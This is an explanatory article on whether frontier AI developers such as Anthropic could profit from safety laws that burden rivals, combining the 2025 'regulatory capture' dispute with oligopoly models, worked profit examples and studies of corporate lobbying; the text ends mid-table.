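# How Frontier AI Developers Can Gain from Safety Laws That Burden Their Rivals

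## What does it mean for a developer to gain from a law that costs it money?

AI safety laws may require companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models to test them for dangerous abilities, publish how they manage the risks, or report serious accidents to the government. Complying costs money, but rarely the same amount for every company. If a law costs one developer little and its competitors a lot, that developer may win enough customers from them, or raise its prices enough, to end up richer than it would have been without the law. Economists have studied these gains for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries such as trucking and banking. The idea's application to AI drew wide public attention in October 2025, when a White House official accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of using safety laws this way.

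### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech about his fear of the technology he helps to build. He said that AI systems show signs of recognising their own situation, and he took these as symptoms of something inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict. He also called AI a "real and mysterious creature", and Nextgov quoted the phrase in its account of the quarrel, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

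David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg).

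There is little public evidence for the charge that Anthropic caused the state laws. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little to suggest that the company had brought them about single-handedly, noting that it had recently backed one Californian bill, SB 53, after opposing a similar effort the year before. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, no other major AI company publicly supported SB 53 before it passed. That makes Anthropic's support conspicuous, but it doesn't show that the legislature would have dropped the bill without it.

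Clark answered on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard. He added that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing", that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, and that it had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and hoped that modest rules now would spare AI the kind of restrictive reaction that nuclear power faced. In these replies, Clark disputed the harm to startups but did not settle whether Anthropic would gain at the expense of its larger rivals.

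A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same defence in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He also wrote that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. That is a good argument about startups that build products on Claude, but a poor one about startups that train competing models or sell access to open-weight models (models that others can run and modify because their makers have published the trained parameters). Sacks's phrase "startup ecosystem" covers both customers and rivals, and Anthropic can gain only from costs that fall on the rivals.

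Sacks has since said more about how he thinks the harm comes about. Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) reported his complaint in December 2025 that fifty states running in fifty directions would be hard on small companies. He was objecting to a patchwork of laws, and Anthropic says it would also prefer one federal standard. They disagree over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. As Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) described, Anthropic had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that offered no federal rules in their place.

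By August 2026 Sacks had left his post and widened his charge. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, summarised it as the claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily obey, eliminating startups and open-source models as competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller ones, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content. Sacks has commercial ties to AI too. Gizmodo noted that his firm, Craft Ventures, invested in the AI startup Vultron in July 2025, though Sacks and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings.

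### What the laws ask for, and who competes

Most AI safety laws and bills draw on the same few duties. Developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test their models for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them, and they must report serious incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who raise safety concerns. Stricter proposals add testing before release and audits of a developer's models or safety practices by independent evaluators. Anthropic's 2026 draft federal bill goes further. It aims to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, according to the company's head of federal affairs, whom thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Such laws usually apply only to frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest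 capability of the time, identified by revenue or by the amount of computation used in training. In late 2026 the American frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and several Chinese laboratories compete with them, some by publishing open-weight models. Their ranking varies with the test. In August 2026 Kahn reported that on a new benchmark of text games with hidden rules, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 20% of the hardest games, while models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories solved less than 5%.

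### Three claims in one accusation

The charge that Anthropic pursues "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering" combines three claims: that Anthropic would gain from the laws it supports, that it supports them because it expects to gain, and that the laws leave people in general worse off than they would be without them. In public argument, people tend to move from one claim to the next. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took the core of Sacks's charge to be that talk of AI safety is just a commercial tactic, which is a claim only about motive. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, cites the restrictions Anthropic has sought and its valuation to conclude that it is rigging the industry's rules. A high valuation shows that Anthropic has a lot at stake,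 but it is very little evidence of why the company holds its views and no evidence of whether the rules are good.

An example shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose a city wants to require every restaurant kitchen to record its refrigerator temperatures electronically. A chain with forty kitchens already owns suitable software and would spend an extra $500 a year per kitchen, while an independent restaurant would spend $3,000.

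In the first scenario, the chain's owner thinks the rule is a nuisance and testifies against it. The city adopts it anyway, and food poisoning falls enough to justify the expense. Some independents raise their prices, diners move to the chain, and the extra business more than covers the chain's cost of complying. The owner has gained from a rule that she opposed and that benefited the public.

Now change the story so that she lobbies for the rule in the hope of ruining the independents. They club together, buy a cheap monitoring service and lose no customers. She is $20,000 a year poorer with nothing to show for it, and diners are safer. The accusation about her motive is true, and the other two claims are false. (This is why the motive claim has to speak of what a firm expects. Firms misjudge laws as they misjudge everything else.)

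Or suppose that refrigerators never caused the illness, so the records prevent nothing. The rule costs the chain and the independents about the same, and diners pay a little more everywhere. The owner supported the rule sincerely, because one of her customers had once fallen ill. In this case, only the claim that the rule harms the public is true.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. To find out whether a developer gains, one has to compare its costs under a law with its rivals' costs and see how prices and sales change. Evidence about motive has to come from the firm's conduct, especially when its stated principles conflict with its commercial interest. Whether the public loses depends on how much danger the law removes and how much it costs everyone, including customers.

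Kahn also uses restaurants to answer Sacks, borrowing a quip from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn concedes that large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to obey than small restaurants do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. So a rule can favour big firms and still be worth having. The comparison is less reassuring about AI, because the frontier has perhaps a dozen serious competitors and losing two or three would matter, while a city can lose a hundred restaurants and still have plenty. Amodei himself accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models take so much computing hardware to train and run.

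Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of rules whose costs are hard on small firms. The United States requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large, established firms can handle the costs of doing so far better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argues that rules with good effects on balance can still weaken competition.

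### Capture, bootleggers and rivals' costs

Most people trace Sacks's term to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation it lives under, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was challenging the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. An industry can ask the state for cash, for barriers against new competitors, for measures against substitute products, or for help in fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive of these, because a subsidy draws in newcomers who then share it. Stigler therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

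One of Stigler's tests looked at American weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were higher where more farms had trucks, where railways carried freight over long distances (on which trucks competed poorly), and where the roads were better. These factors together explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits his theory but doesn't rule out public-spirited reasons, since a state with poor roads has good reason to keep heavy trucks off them.

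In popular use, "regulatory capture" has a narrower meaning. It refers to an agency that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to supervise, perhaps because officials hope for jobs there. AEI's *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024) notes that this picture has overshadowed Stigler's thesis about where the rules come from. For Stigler, nobody needs to corrupt the agency, because the industry obtained the law and shaped it to suit itself. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in his article. It came to be attached to his sentence about acquired regulation, as ProMarket (2021) recounts. The broad definition used from here on covers both meanings: regulatory capture is regulation made or run for the benefit of the regulated industry, or part of it, and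 not of the public. A law that enriches a developer is therefore not capture if it also protects the public well enough to be worth its cost.

Sacks's charge is closer to Stigler's meaning than to the popular one, since he accuses Anthropic of procuring laws, not of corrupting an agency. But it doesn't match Stigler's account closely. Stigler wrote mostly about industries acting together, and Anthropic stood apart from its industry over SB 53. He also thought that politics gives small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market. When the federal government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. On that reasoning, one would expect politics to produce exemptions for small AI companies whatever Anthropic wanted. Stigler's thesis is also probably too strong. Another ProMarket essay,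 written for the fiftieth anniversary of his article, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the sentence about acquired regulation as the prime example.

Bruce Yandle reviewed the cost of proposed federal regulations while working in government in the 1970s. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose the expensive ones, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought such efforts succeed best when they address a widely shared public concern.

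The Baptists in Yandle's theory can be sincere, and right about alcohol. The word "fear-mongering", by contrast, implies that the moral case is a pretence. One company can be both bootlegger and Baptist if its executives believe their warnings and its shareholders profit when governments act on them. Appeals to fairness don't show which role is dominant. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". In the abstract of a later paper, *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, Yandle warns that what companies present to regulators as levelling the field often favours those with the most influence.

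*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains in detail how a firm can profit from a cost that it also has to pay, which neither Stigler nor Yandle did. Salop and Scheffman start from predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out smaller ones and hopes to recover the money later. They argue that raising rivals' costs is safer because the rivals don't have to leave the market. A rival with higher costs soon cuts its output, so the firm can raise its price or take a larger share at once. Regulation is one of several ways to do this. A compulsory product standard, for example, may shut competitors out while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing.

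Raising rivals' costs can work even when the firm's own costs rise substantially. Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis by Oliver Williamson. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, dates it to 1968 and counts it among the earliest examples of the strategy. In Williamson's case, the large firms in an industry accepted a wage agreement that applied to everyone. They paid the higher wages too, but they relied more on machinery and less on labour, so the agreement hurt their smaller competitors more. An AI developer that already employs a large safety staff might be in the same position relative to a rival that would have to hire its own. Whether it would profit depends on how much the rivals' higher costs raise the price it can charge, compared with the rise in its own costs.

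Salop and Scheffman also separate three questions that the accusation against Anthropic combines: whether a strategy is profitable for the firm, whether it injures competitors, and whether it makes consumers worse off. Consumers usually do lose, because higher costs raise prices. But if the strategy also makes consumers value the product more, they may be better off even at the higher price. A safety law might do that for AI by making models more trustworthy. It might also protect people who never buy the product, whose safety Salop and Scheffman's measure of consumer welfare doesn't include.

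## When does a costly rule raise a firm's profit?

A firm can profit from a cost it shares with its competitors only if they bear more of it than the firm does. How much more depends on the market. Economists usually start with quantity competition, or Cournot competition, in which a few firms each decide how much to sell and the price settles where customers buy the whole amount. According to *Cost Variations in a Differentiated Good Oligopoly* (2023), this is a reasonable assumption for industries with limited capacity. AI fits that description in at least one respect, since a developer has to secure computing hardware before it can serve more customers.

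### The profit condition

Let n firms sell identical products at the price P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity they sell. Customers would buy nothing at price a, and the price falls by b for each additional unit sold. Each firm has a constant cost per unit, c, which may differ between firms. For now, there are no fixed costs.

A firm sells q units at price P, and each unit costs it c. Selling one more unit earns it P − c but lowers the price by b on the q units it already sells, a loss of bq. The firm expands until the gain equals the loss, so P − c = bq. Its profit is its margin times its quantity, (P − c)q, which therefore equals (P − c)²/b. Anything that widens the gap between the market price and the firm's unit cost raises its profit.

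To find the price, add up the equation P − c = bq over all n firms. Write R for the sum of the rivals' unit costs. The left-hand sides add up to nP − c − R, and the right-hand sides to bQ, which is the same as a − P. Solving for the price gives

P = (a + c + R) / (n + 1).

Subtract c to get the firm's margin, square it and divide by b. The firm's profit is

(a − nc + R)² / (b(n + 1)²).

If a rule adds a dollar to the firm's own unit cost in a market of n firms, the price rises by only 1/(n + 1) of a dollar, and the firm absorbs the rest. If it adds a dollar to one rival's unit cost, the price rises by the same amount, and the firm keeps the whole increase. The firm therefore gains only if its rivals' unit costs rise by a total of more than n dollars for each dollar added to its own. Averaged over its n − 1 rivals, that is more than n/(n − 1) dollars each, or more than $2 with one rival, $1.50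 with two, and $1.25 with four. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Kennard uses the same kind of model to explain why some companies lobby for climate laws that raise their own costs, and concludes that they do so only when they have a significant cost advantage over their competitors.

When a = 100, b = 1 and two firms both have unit costs of 40, the price is 60, and each firm sells 20 units and earns a profit of 400. If a safety rule adds 2 to the unit cost of one firm, the leader, and 6 to its rival's, the price rises to 62.67. The leader's margin grows from 20 to 20.67, it sells slightly more, and its profit rises to about 427. The rival's profit drops to about 278.

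If the rule adds 2 to the leader's cost per unit and 3 to the rival's, the price rises by only 1.67. That doesn't cover the leader's added cost, so its profit falls to about 387 even though the rival bears the larger burden. The leader's profit would be unchanged if the rival's cost rose by 4 instead.

| Added to leader's unit cost | Added to rival's unit cost | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
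|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 3 | 61.67 | 387 | 348 |
| 2 | 4 | 62 | 400 | 324 |
| 2 | 6 | 62.67 | 427 | 278 |
| 4 | 4 | 62.67 | 348 | 348 |

A larger burden on rivals is therefore not enough. Anyone who accuses a developer of profiting from a law has to show that its rivals' costs rise by enough to lift the price past the developer's own added cost. (The test is much easier to pass for a firm that already does voluntarily what the law requires. Its added cost is zero, so any burden on a rival helps it.)

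In this model the price depends only on the sum of the firms' costs, so customers pay 62.67 whether the rule adds 2 to one firm's cost and 6 to the other's, or 4 to each. The two firms together earn slightly more under the unequal split, about 705 against 697, because the lower-cost firm produces more of the output. *Cost Variations in a Differentiated Good Oligopoly* goes further for markets where the products differ, finding that consumers as well as producers gain when unit costs vary more around the same average. So while all the firms stay in business, customers lose from the total cost that the rule adds, but splitting it unevenly doesn't in itself harm them.

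Exempting a competitor makes it harder for a regulated firm to gain, because the exempt firm counts as one of the n firms but contributes nothing to the rivals' added costs. If a third firm with a unit cost of 40 joins the example, each of the three earns 225. If the rule then adds 2 to the leader's cost, 6 to the first rival's and nothing to the newcomer's, the leader still earns 225, because the 6 added to its rivals' costs is three times its own 2. The burdened rival's profit falls to 121, and the exempt firm's rises to 289. The proofs published with *The Enemy of My Enemy* establish this effect in general for foreign firms that a domestic law doesn't reach, and show that those firms always gain from the law. A developer that wanted to profit from an American safety law would therefore want it to reach as many competitors as possible, including small ones and Chinese ones. By this reasoning,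 the revenue exemption that Anthropic proposed for SB 53 works against the company's own interest, to the extent that the exempt companies compete with it at all.

The formula holds only while every firm sells something. *Oligopoly Games under Asymmetric Costs and an Application to Energy Production* (Ledvina and Sircar, 2011) stresses that some firms may sell nothing when costs are unequal. If the leader's unit cost is 42, the rival stops selling once its own unit cost reaches 71. The leader then has the market to itself and earns a profit of 841, which a heavier burden on the rival would not increase.

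The assumption of a straight-line demand curve also matters. Under that assumption, if a rule raises two firms' unit costs by the same amount, they can pass only two thirds of the increase on to customers, so both lose. Kimmel (1992), in *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits*, allows for other curves and finds that a cost increase may benefit some or even all firms, depending on their market shares, their number and the fraction of the cost that they pass on. Michaelis (1994), in *Regulate us, please!*, likewise finds that whether firms can gain depends on how the cost differences between them relate to the structure of the industry. The demand curve for frontier AI models would be hard to estimate because the models change every few months, so the ratio n/(n − 1) is better treated as a rough guide than as an exact threshold.

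### One large firm and many small ones

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) models one large firm that sets the price and many small competitors that take it as given. At any price, the large firm can sell whatever customers want beyond what the small firms supply, which economists call its residual demand. When higher costs make the small firms supply less, the large firm can sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If a rule lets it sell the same quantity for $3 more per unit and raises its average cost by $2, it earns $1 more per unit, even before it adjusts its price or output any further.

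The two-firm example gives the same results under this test. If the leader's sales stay at 20 units, a rival whose unit cost rises by 6 would cut its sales by 3. That would raise the price by 3, which is more than the 2 added to the leader's unit cost. A rival whose unit cost rises by 3 would cut its sales by only 1.5, and the price would rise by 1.5, which is less than the leader's added cost.

The effect of a rule on a large firm's profit depends on how it changes the large firm's average cost and its small rivals' marginal cost, which is the cost of the last unit they find worth selling. A rule can affect these very differently. Suppose a law requires a safety assessment for every business customer. A large developer might build an automated system once and spread the expense over a million customers, while a small one pays a consultant for each contract. Because of the consultant's fee,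 the small developer turns away customers it would otherwise have served, and the large developer can take them.

Salop and Scheffman find that raising rivals' costs is more likely to be profitable when the small firms cut their supply sharply, when the large firm's average cost hardly rises, and when neither customers nor the small firms respond much to a change in price. The last condition is doubtful for AI because any company with suitable servers can offer more access to open-weight models when prices rise. This limits how far a closed developer can raise its prices.

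A costly rule may raise the small firms' profits as well, because they too can charge the higher price. Salop and Scheffman point out that raising rivals' costs in this way may be closer to collusion than predation. The price can also fall, if the rule makes the small firms' supply respond more strongly to price. Total welfare can rise if production moves from high-cost firms to a low-cost one, though it always falls if the large firm doesn't expand its output. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that they leave out countermeasures by the small firms. This is a serious omission for AI, where the rivals include Google and Meta, which are large and unlikely to take someone else's price as given.

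### Fixed costs

A cost per unit changes the price because it changes how much each firm chooses to sell. A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit fee, is the same however much a firm sells, so it gives no firm a reason to sell less. As long as the same firms stay in the market, the price doesn't change, and each firm's profit falls by the amount of the fee. A firm can profit from a fixed cost only if the cost drives a competitor out or stops one from entering.

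In the earlier example, two firms earn 400 each. If a third firm can enter by spending 150 that it can't recover, and each of the three would then earn 225, the newcomer would have 75 left after its entry cost, so it enters. If a rule imposes a compliance cost of 100 on every firm, the newcomer would lose 25 (225 − 150 − 100), so it stays out. The two incumbents then earn 300 each after paying the compliance cost. Each pays as much to comply as the newcomer would have, but is still 75 better off than with no rule and a third competitor.

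The rule raises the incumbents' profit only if compliance costs between 75 and 175. Below 75, the newcomer would enter anyway, and the incumbents would pay for compliance without keeping it out. Above 175, they would earn more by sharing the market. And if nobody was going to enter, the rule just cuts each incumbent's profit from 400 to 300. Showing that a developer gains from a fixed cost therefore requires identifying a competitor that would otherwise have entered or stayed.

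Hviid and Olczak show that an increase in fixed costs can also raise a firm's profit by driving out a rival that is already in the market. In the example, each firm's profit before fixed costs is 900 if it is alone, 400 with two firms, 225 with three and 144 with four. Each extra competitor reduces the others' profit by less than the one before. This pattern is enough for their result, and most models of competition among a few firms share it. Suppose that fixed costs are 150, so three firms make 75 each and a fourth would lose money. If a rule raises fixed costs to 225, three firms can no longer make a profit. One leaves, and the other two make 175 each, although their own fixed costs have risen by as much as those of the firm that left.

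Even a less efficient firm can gain from a rule that raises both firms' fixed costs. For example, if one firm has a unit cost of 42 and its rival 38, they earn 324 and 484 without fixed costs. A fixed cost of 484 each wipes out the more efficient firm's profit. If that firm leaves, the other earns 841 − 484 = 357, which is more than it had before. But if both stay, the less efficient firm loses 160. Hviid and Olczak argue that no firm would push for higher costs if it intended to leave, so the rival infers that the firm pushing for them will stay and therefore leaves the market. This argument depends heavily on the rival drawing that inference. In AI, the best-funded firm seems more likely to outlast the others, which would favour Google or Meta over Anthropic.

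Hviid and Olczak also observe that compliance costs typically don't depend on output. If that holds for AI safety laws, much of the dispute over who profits from them is about whether they keep companies from entering the market or make them leave it. Having to write a safety framework won't make a company with billions of dollars in revenue abandon frontier AI.

### Four kinds of cost

The fixed part of a law's cost falls hardest on firms with little revenue to spread it over. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year takes 5% of a company's revenue if the company earns $100 million, but 0.05% if it earns $10 billion. The fixed cost also burdens firms with no revenue yet, which may be the ones an incumbent most wants to keep out.

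Some costs grow with the amount a firm sells. If a law required developers to run a filter over every answer a model gives, each answer would cost a little more to produce. This is the kind of cost in the profit formula. It hurts developers whose filters need more computing power than their rivals', and it raises the price customers pay. Testing before release is a fixed cost for each model, because once a model has passed, the expense no longer affects how much of it the developer wants to sell. But a developer that releases ten specialised models has to pay for testing ten times as often as a rival with a single general model. It may drop some of those models, which would hurt the customers who used them.

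Delay costs a firm the sales it would have made while waiting. If a model stays competitive for 120 days, a 30-day review takes away a quarter of its selling time. But a delay can benefit a company whose existing model is still the best on the market if it holds up a challenger's better model. The company can keep selling its model while the challenger waits, and the challenger's investors may run out of patience.

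Finally, some products cannot meet certain duties at any price. A law might, for example, require developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models. A company that runs its model only on servers it controls can comply. A company that has published its model's weights can't, because it has no way to recall the copies on other people's machines. It could comply in future only by no longer publishing weights, which may mean giving up its business. A competitor can gain a great deal from this. In the example with two firms, if such a duty removes the rival, the leader would still earn 400 even if its own unit cost rose from 40 to 60. One duty of this kind may therefore matter more than all the reporting requirements in a bill, so it is the first thing to look for when working out who would gain.

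### What the losers would spend to stop it

A law that would enrich one firm still has to pass, and the firms it would hurt can lobby too. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, treat the contest as a kind of auction between producers who gain from a rule and those who lose. Each side can spend money on lobbying, litigation or campaign contributions, up to the amount it has at stake. Under these assumptions, the gainers win only if they gain more than the losers lose, so the rule must raise the industry's total profit.

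The rule that adds 2 to the leader's cost and 6 to the rival's fails this test badly. The leader gains 27 and the rival loses 122, so the rival could outspend the leader by more than four to one. A rule that keeps out a newcomer does much better. In the fixed-cost example, the two incumbents gain 75 each, and the newcomer loses only the 75 it hoped to make. Salop and colleagues explain that newcomers generally have less to lose than established firms because they haven't yet sunk money into the business, so shutting them out is a "better buy" than burdening an established competitor.

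Something similar holds for small rivals already in the market. With two firms and linear demand, a small cost imposed on the rival alone raises the leader's profit by more than it lowers the rival's only if the leader sells more than twice as much as the rival. This part of the theory best supports Sacks, since it predicts that successful rules will mostly burden startups and other small competitors. It gives less reason to expect that Anthropic could push through a law aimed at OpenAI or Google.

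How much a firm must spend to win also affects which rule it will ask for. Salop and colleagues compare two rules: one brings the gainers 100 and costs the losers 80, and the other brings the gainers 90 and costs the losers 50. If the gainers can win just by threatening to outspend the losers, they prefer the first rule. If they actually have to spend as much as the losers stand to lose, the first rule leaves them with 20 and the second with 40, so they choose the second, which harms the losers less.

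A dominant firm may even want a rule that permanently raises its own costs. Its smaller rivals fear that it will cut prices once the rule is in place, and higher costs would give it a reason not to. The rivals would then expect to lose less from the rule and would spend less on opposing it.

Unlike real legislatures, the one Salop and colleagues model sells laws to the highest bidder. Their model also leaves out consumers and assumes that each group of firms acts together, though in practice firms often leave the lobbying to others who share their interest. In their view, if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in monopoly profits, we can rule out that firms sought it for that purpose. But showing that a rule could do both doesn't prove that firms sought it for that purpose, because a profitable rule may also correct a market failure.

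### Where AI fits these models badly

The examples so far assume identical products, but customers don't treat Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as interchangeable. Suppose that an extra unit sold by the rival lowers the leader's price only half as much as an extra unit of the leader's own. For the leader to profit from a rule, the rival's cost then has to rise by more than four times as much as the leader's, rather than more than twice as much. The rule in the original example, which added 2 to the leader's cost and 6 to the rival's, would now lower the leader's profit instead of raising it. In general, a developer can gain less from its rivals' higher costs when customers are less willing to switch between their products.

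Quality also changes much faster in AI than these models allow for. In the formula, making a product worth 10 more per unit to customers has the same effect as cutting its unit cost by 10, so a rival that has to pay 6 more per unit could make up for it with its next release. But if complying takes scarce researchers away from improving the next AI model, the damage may be far larger than their salaries. Salop and colleagues also set aside the chance that a rule raises demand by improving the product. If greater trust in AI raised a from 100 to 101, the leader's profit under the rule that adds 2 and 3 would return to 400, so a very small change in demand can outweigh the effect of an uneven burden.

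The leader gains only if the rival responds to its higher costs by selling less. The rival may instead hold down its prices to keep its customers, if its investors are willing to pay for market share for years before they expect a profit. Suppose that the rival faces an added cost of 6 but goes on selling 20 units. The leader, with an added cost of 2, can then do no better than to sell 19 units at a price of 61. It earns 361, which is less than it would have earned with no rule.

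The models also treat rivals as separate businesses, but Google owns part of its competitor Anthropic and sells it computing power. If the leader owned 20% of its rival, and this didn't change how much either sold, the rule that adds 2 and 6 would bring the leader 27 as a competitor and cost it about 24 as a shareholder. With a stake of a little over 22%, it would gain nothing. If it also supplied the rival's computing power, it would lose some of those sales too, since a rival with fewer customers needs fewer servers. Conversely, if a law moved customers from Google to Anthropic, Google would recover part of its loss through its shares and cloud sales.

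## Have leading firms in other industries backed rules that hurt their rivals?

Across the American economy, large firms are more likely than small ones to say they support stricter regulation. It is harder to establish whether large firms profit from those rules, and harder still to establish whether that is why they support them. Most of the research covers industries with hundreds or thousands of firms, so its results apply only partly to frontier AI.

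### Who supports costly rules?

American law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients and the issues they raise, but not which side a client is on. Researchers have to work that out from a short description in each report. Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, did so for more than 20,000 reports, classifying a sample by hand and the rest with a machine-learning program trained on that sample. Searching for keywords would not have worked. One client reported its "support" for a Senate resolution that disapproved of a greenhouse gas finding by the Environmental Protection Agency, so the client was against regulation. Other reports contain the word "oppose" only because it appears in the title of a bill.

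Firms supported regulation in about two thirds of the reports that took a clear position, according to an investment newsletter's summary of research by Macedoni and Weinberger, *Companies don't always oppose regulation*. They write in ProMarket that a firm at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than a firm at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The gap is widest in concentrated industries, such as tobacco and beverages, and in industries where compliance is mostly a fixed cost, such as pharmaceuticals.

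Macedoni and Weinberger's explanation is that fixed costs drive weaker competitors out, as in the previous section's examples. In their model, firms of every size resist a rule that raises only the cost per unit. Requiring a fixed cost is stricter than the profit condition because they assume that a rule treats all firms alike.

The program classified reports correctly 86–87% of the time, and a hand check of a separate sample found no systematic bias. But the results have changed a great deal between versions of the paper. For the 2024 draft of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger read 3,086 reports themselves and found 1,434 in support of regulation, 387 against and 1,265 unclear, so 79% of the clear cases were in support. When they ran their program on all 127,850 reports in that sample, it found a clear position in about 34,000 and labelled 97% of those as support.

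The program probably missed a lot of opposition. The researchers had trained it on 70% of the reports they had read and tested it on the other 30%, where its two versions scored 81% and 86%. Opposition was so rare in those reports that a program that never recognised it but got everything else right would have scored about 87%.

The effect of size was also far smaller in the draft, where a firm with ten times the sales of another was about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. Part of the difference probably comes from capital, which the later estimate holds constant and the draft's main estimate does not. Large firms tend to own more capital, and firms with a lot of capital tend to oppose regulation, so the two influences partly cancel out in the draft's estimate. The effect has the same direction in both versions, so the direction deserves more confidence than the figure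 of 12 points.

Lobbying reports also record only what firms choose to write down. The 2024 draft lists ExxonMobil as favouring stricter rules in every case where the researchers could determine its position. The company did publicly back a federal methane rule, but anyone familiar with climate politics will suspect that the reports leave out some opposition, since a firm has little reason to advertise that it opposes a popular rule.

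Debt and equipment matter as well as size. Macedoni and Weinberger find more opposition among firms with heavy debts and with equipment that they can't easily put to another use. A chemical company that has spent billions on a specialised plant may have to rebuild it to comply, whereas a firm whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more cheaply. *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard's study of climate lobbying, also focuses on the cost of adjustment: carbon rules shift market share towards the firms that expect to adjust most cheaply. Even firms that compete with imports may want strict rules if their domestic rivals would suffer enough. Firms with global supply chains can also benefit when a rule raises the price of domestic components that their rivals depend on.

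For AI, Kennard's argument about adjustment costs is more useful than a general rule about size. Google is much larger than Anthropic, so size alone would make Google the likelier supporter of a safety law. If the cost of adjustment matters more, the likeliest supporter is whichever developer already does most of what the law requires, even if it is a smaller one.

None of this establishes why firms support the rules. Macedoni and Weinberger considered three other explanations: that large firms lobby to shape the rules, want to advertise the quality of their products, or want a good reputation. The effect of size remained when they used lobbying expenditure, research spending and ratings of environmental and social conduct as proxies for these motives. However, such ratings are a crude measure of a company's concern for its reputation. A large firm may also have more to lose than a small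 one if an accident at another company turns the public against the whole industry. An AI developer could support a testing law for that reason, without expecting any competitor to leave the market.

Firms' comments to regulators on particular proposals are better evidence of motive. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, collected most of the comments submitted on proposed federal rules and used machine learning to identify each firm's position. Large firms opposed regulation in general but pushed for the rules that hurt small firms. This pattern fits a strategy of raising rivals' costs, though a large firm might also support such rules simply because it finds them cheap to follow. A general taste for regulation or a wish to look responsible would not easily explain the pattern.

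### Do large firms end up better off?

Singla mainly studies what happens after the rules take effect. American agencies have to estimate the cost of major regulations and say whether these will affect small firms. Singla found exact yearly costs for 400 rules and used them to train a program to extract the costs of other major rules. The data cover 1970 to 2018 and include environmental, workplace and food safety rules, but not financial or antitrust rules, for which agencies give no such costs. By 2018 the yearly cost had grown by almost $1 trillion, or roughly 5% of American GDP. The average cost over the period was $9,093 per employee for a small firm and $5,246 for a large one.

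Singla then compared small and large firms in the same state, industry and year. When regulatory costs doubled, the two groups moved apart:

| Effect of a doubling in regulatory costs | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
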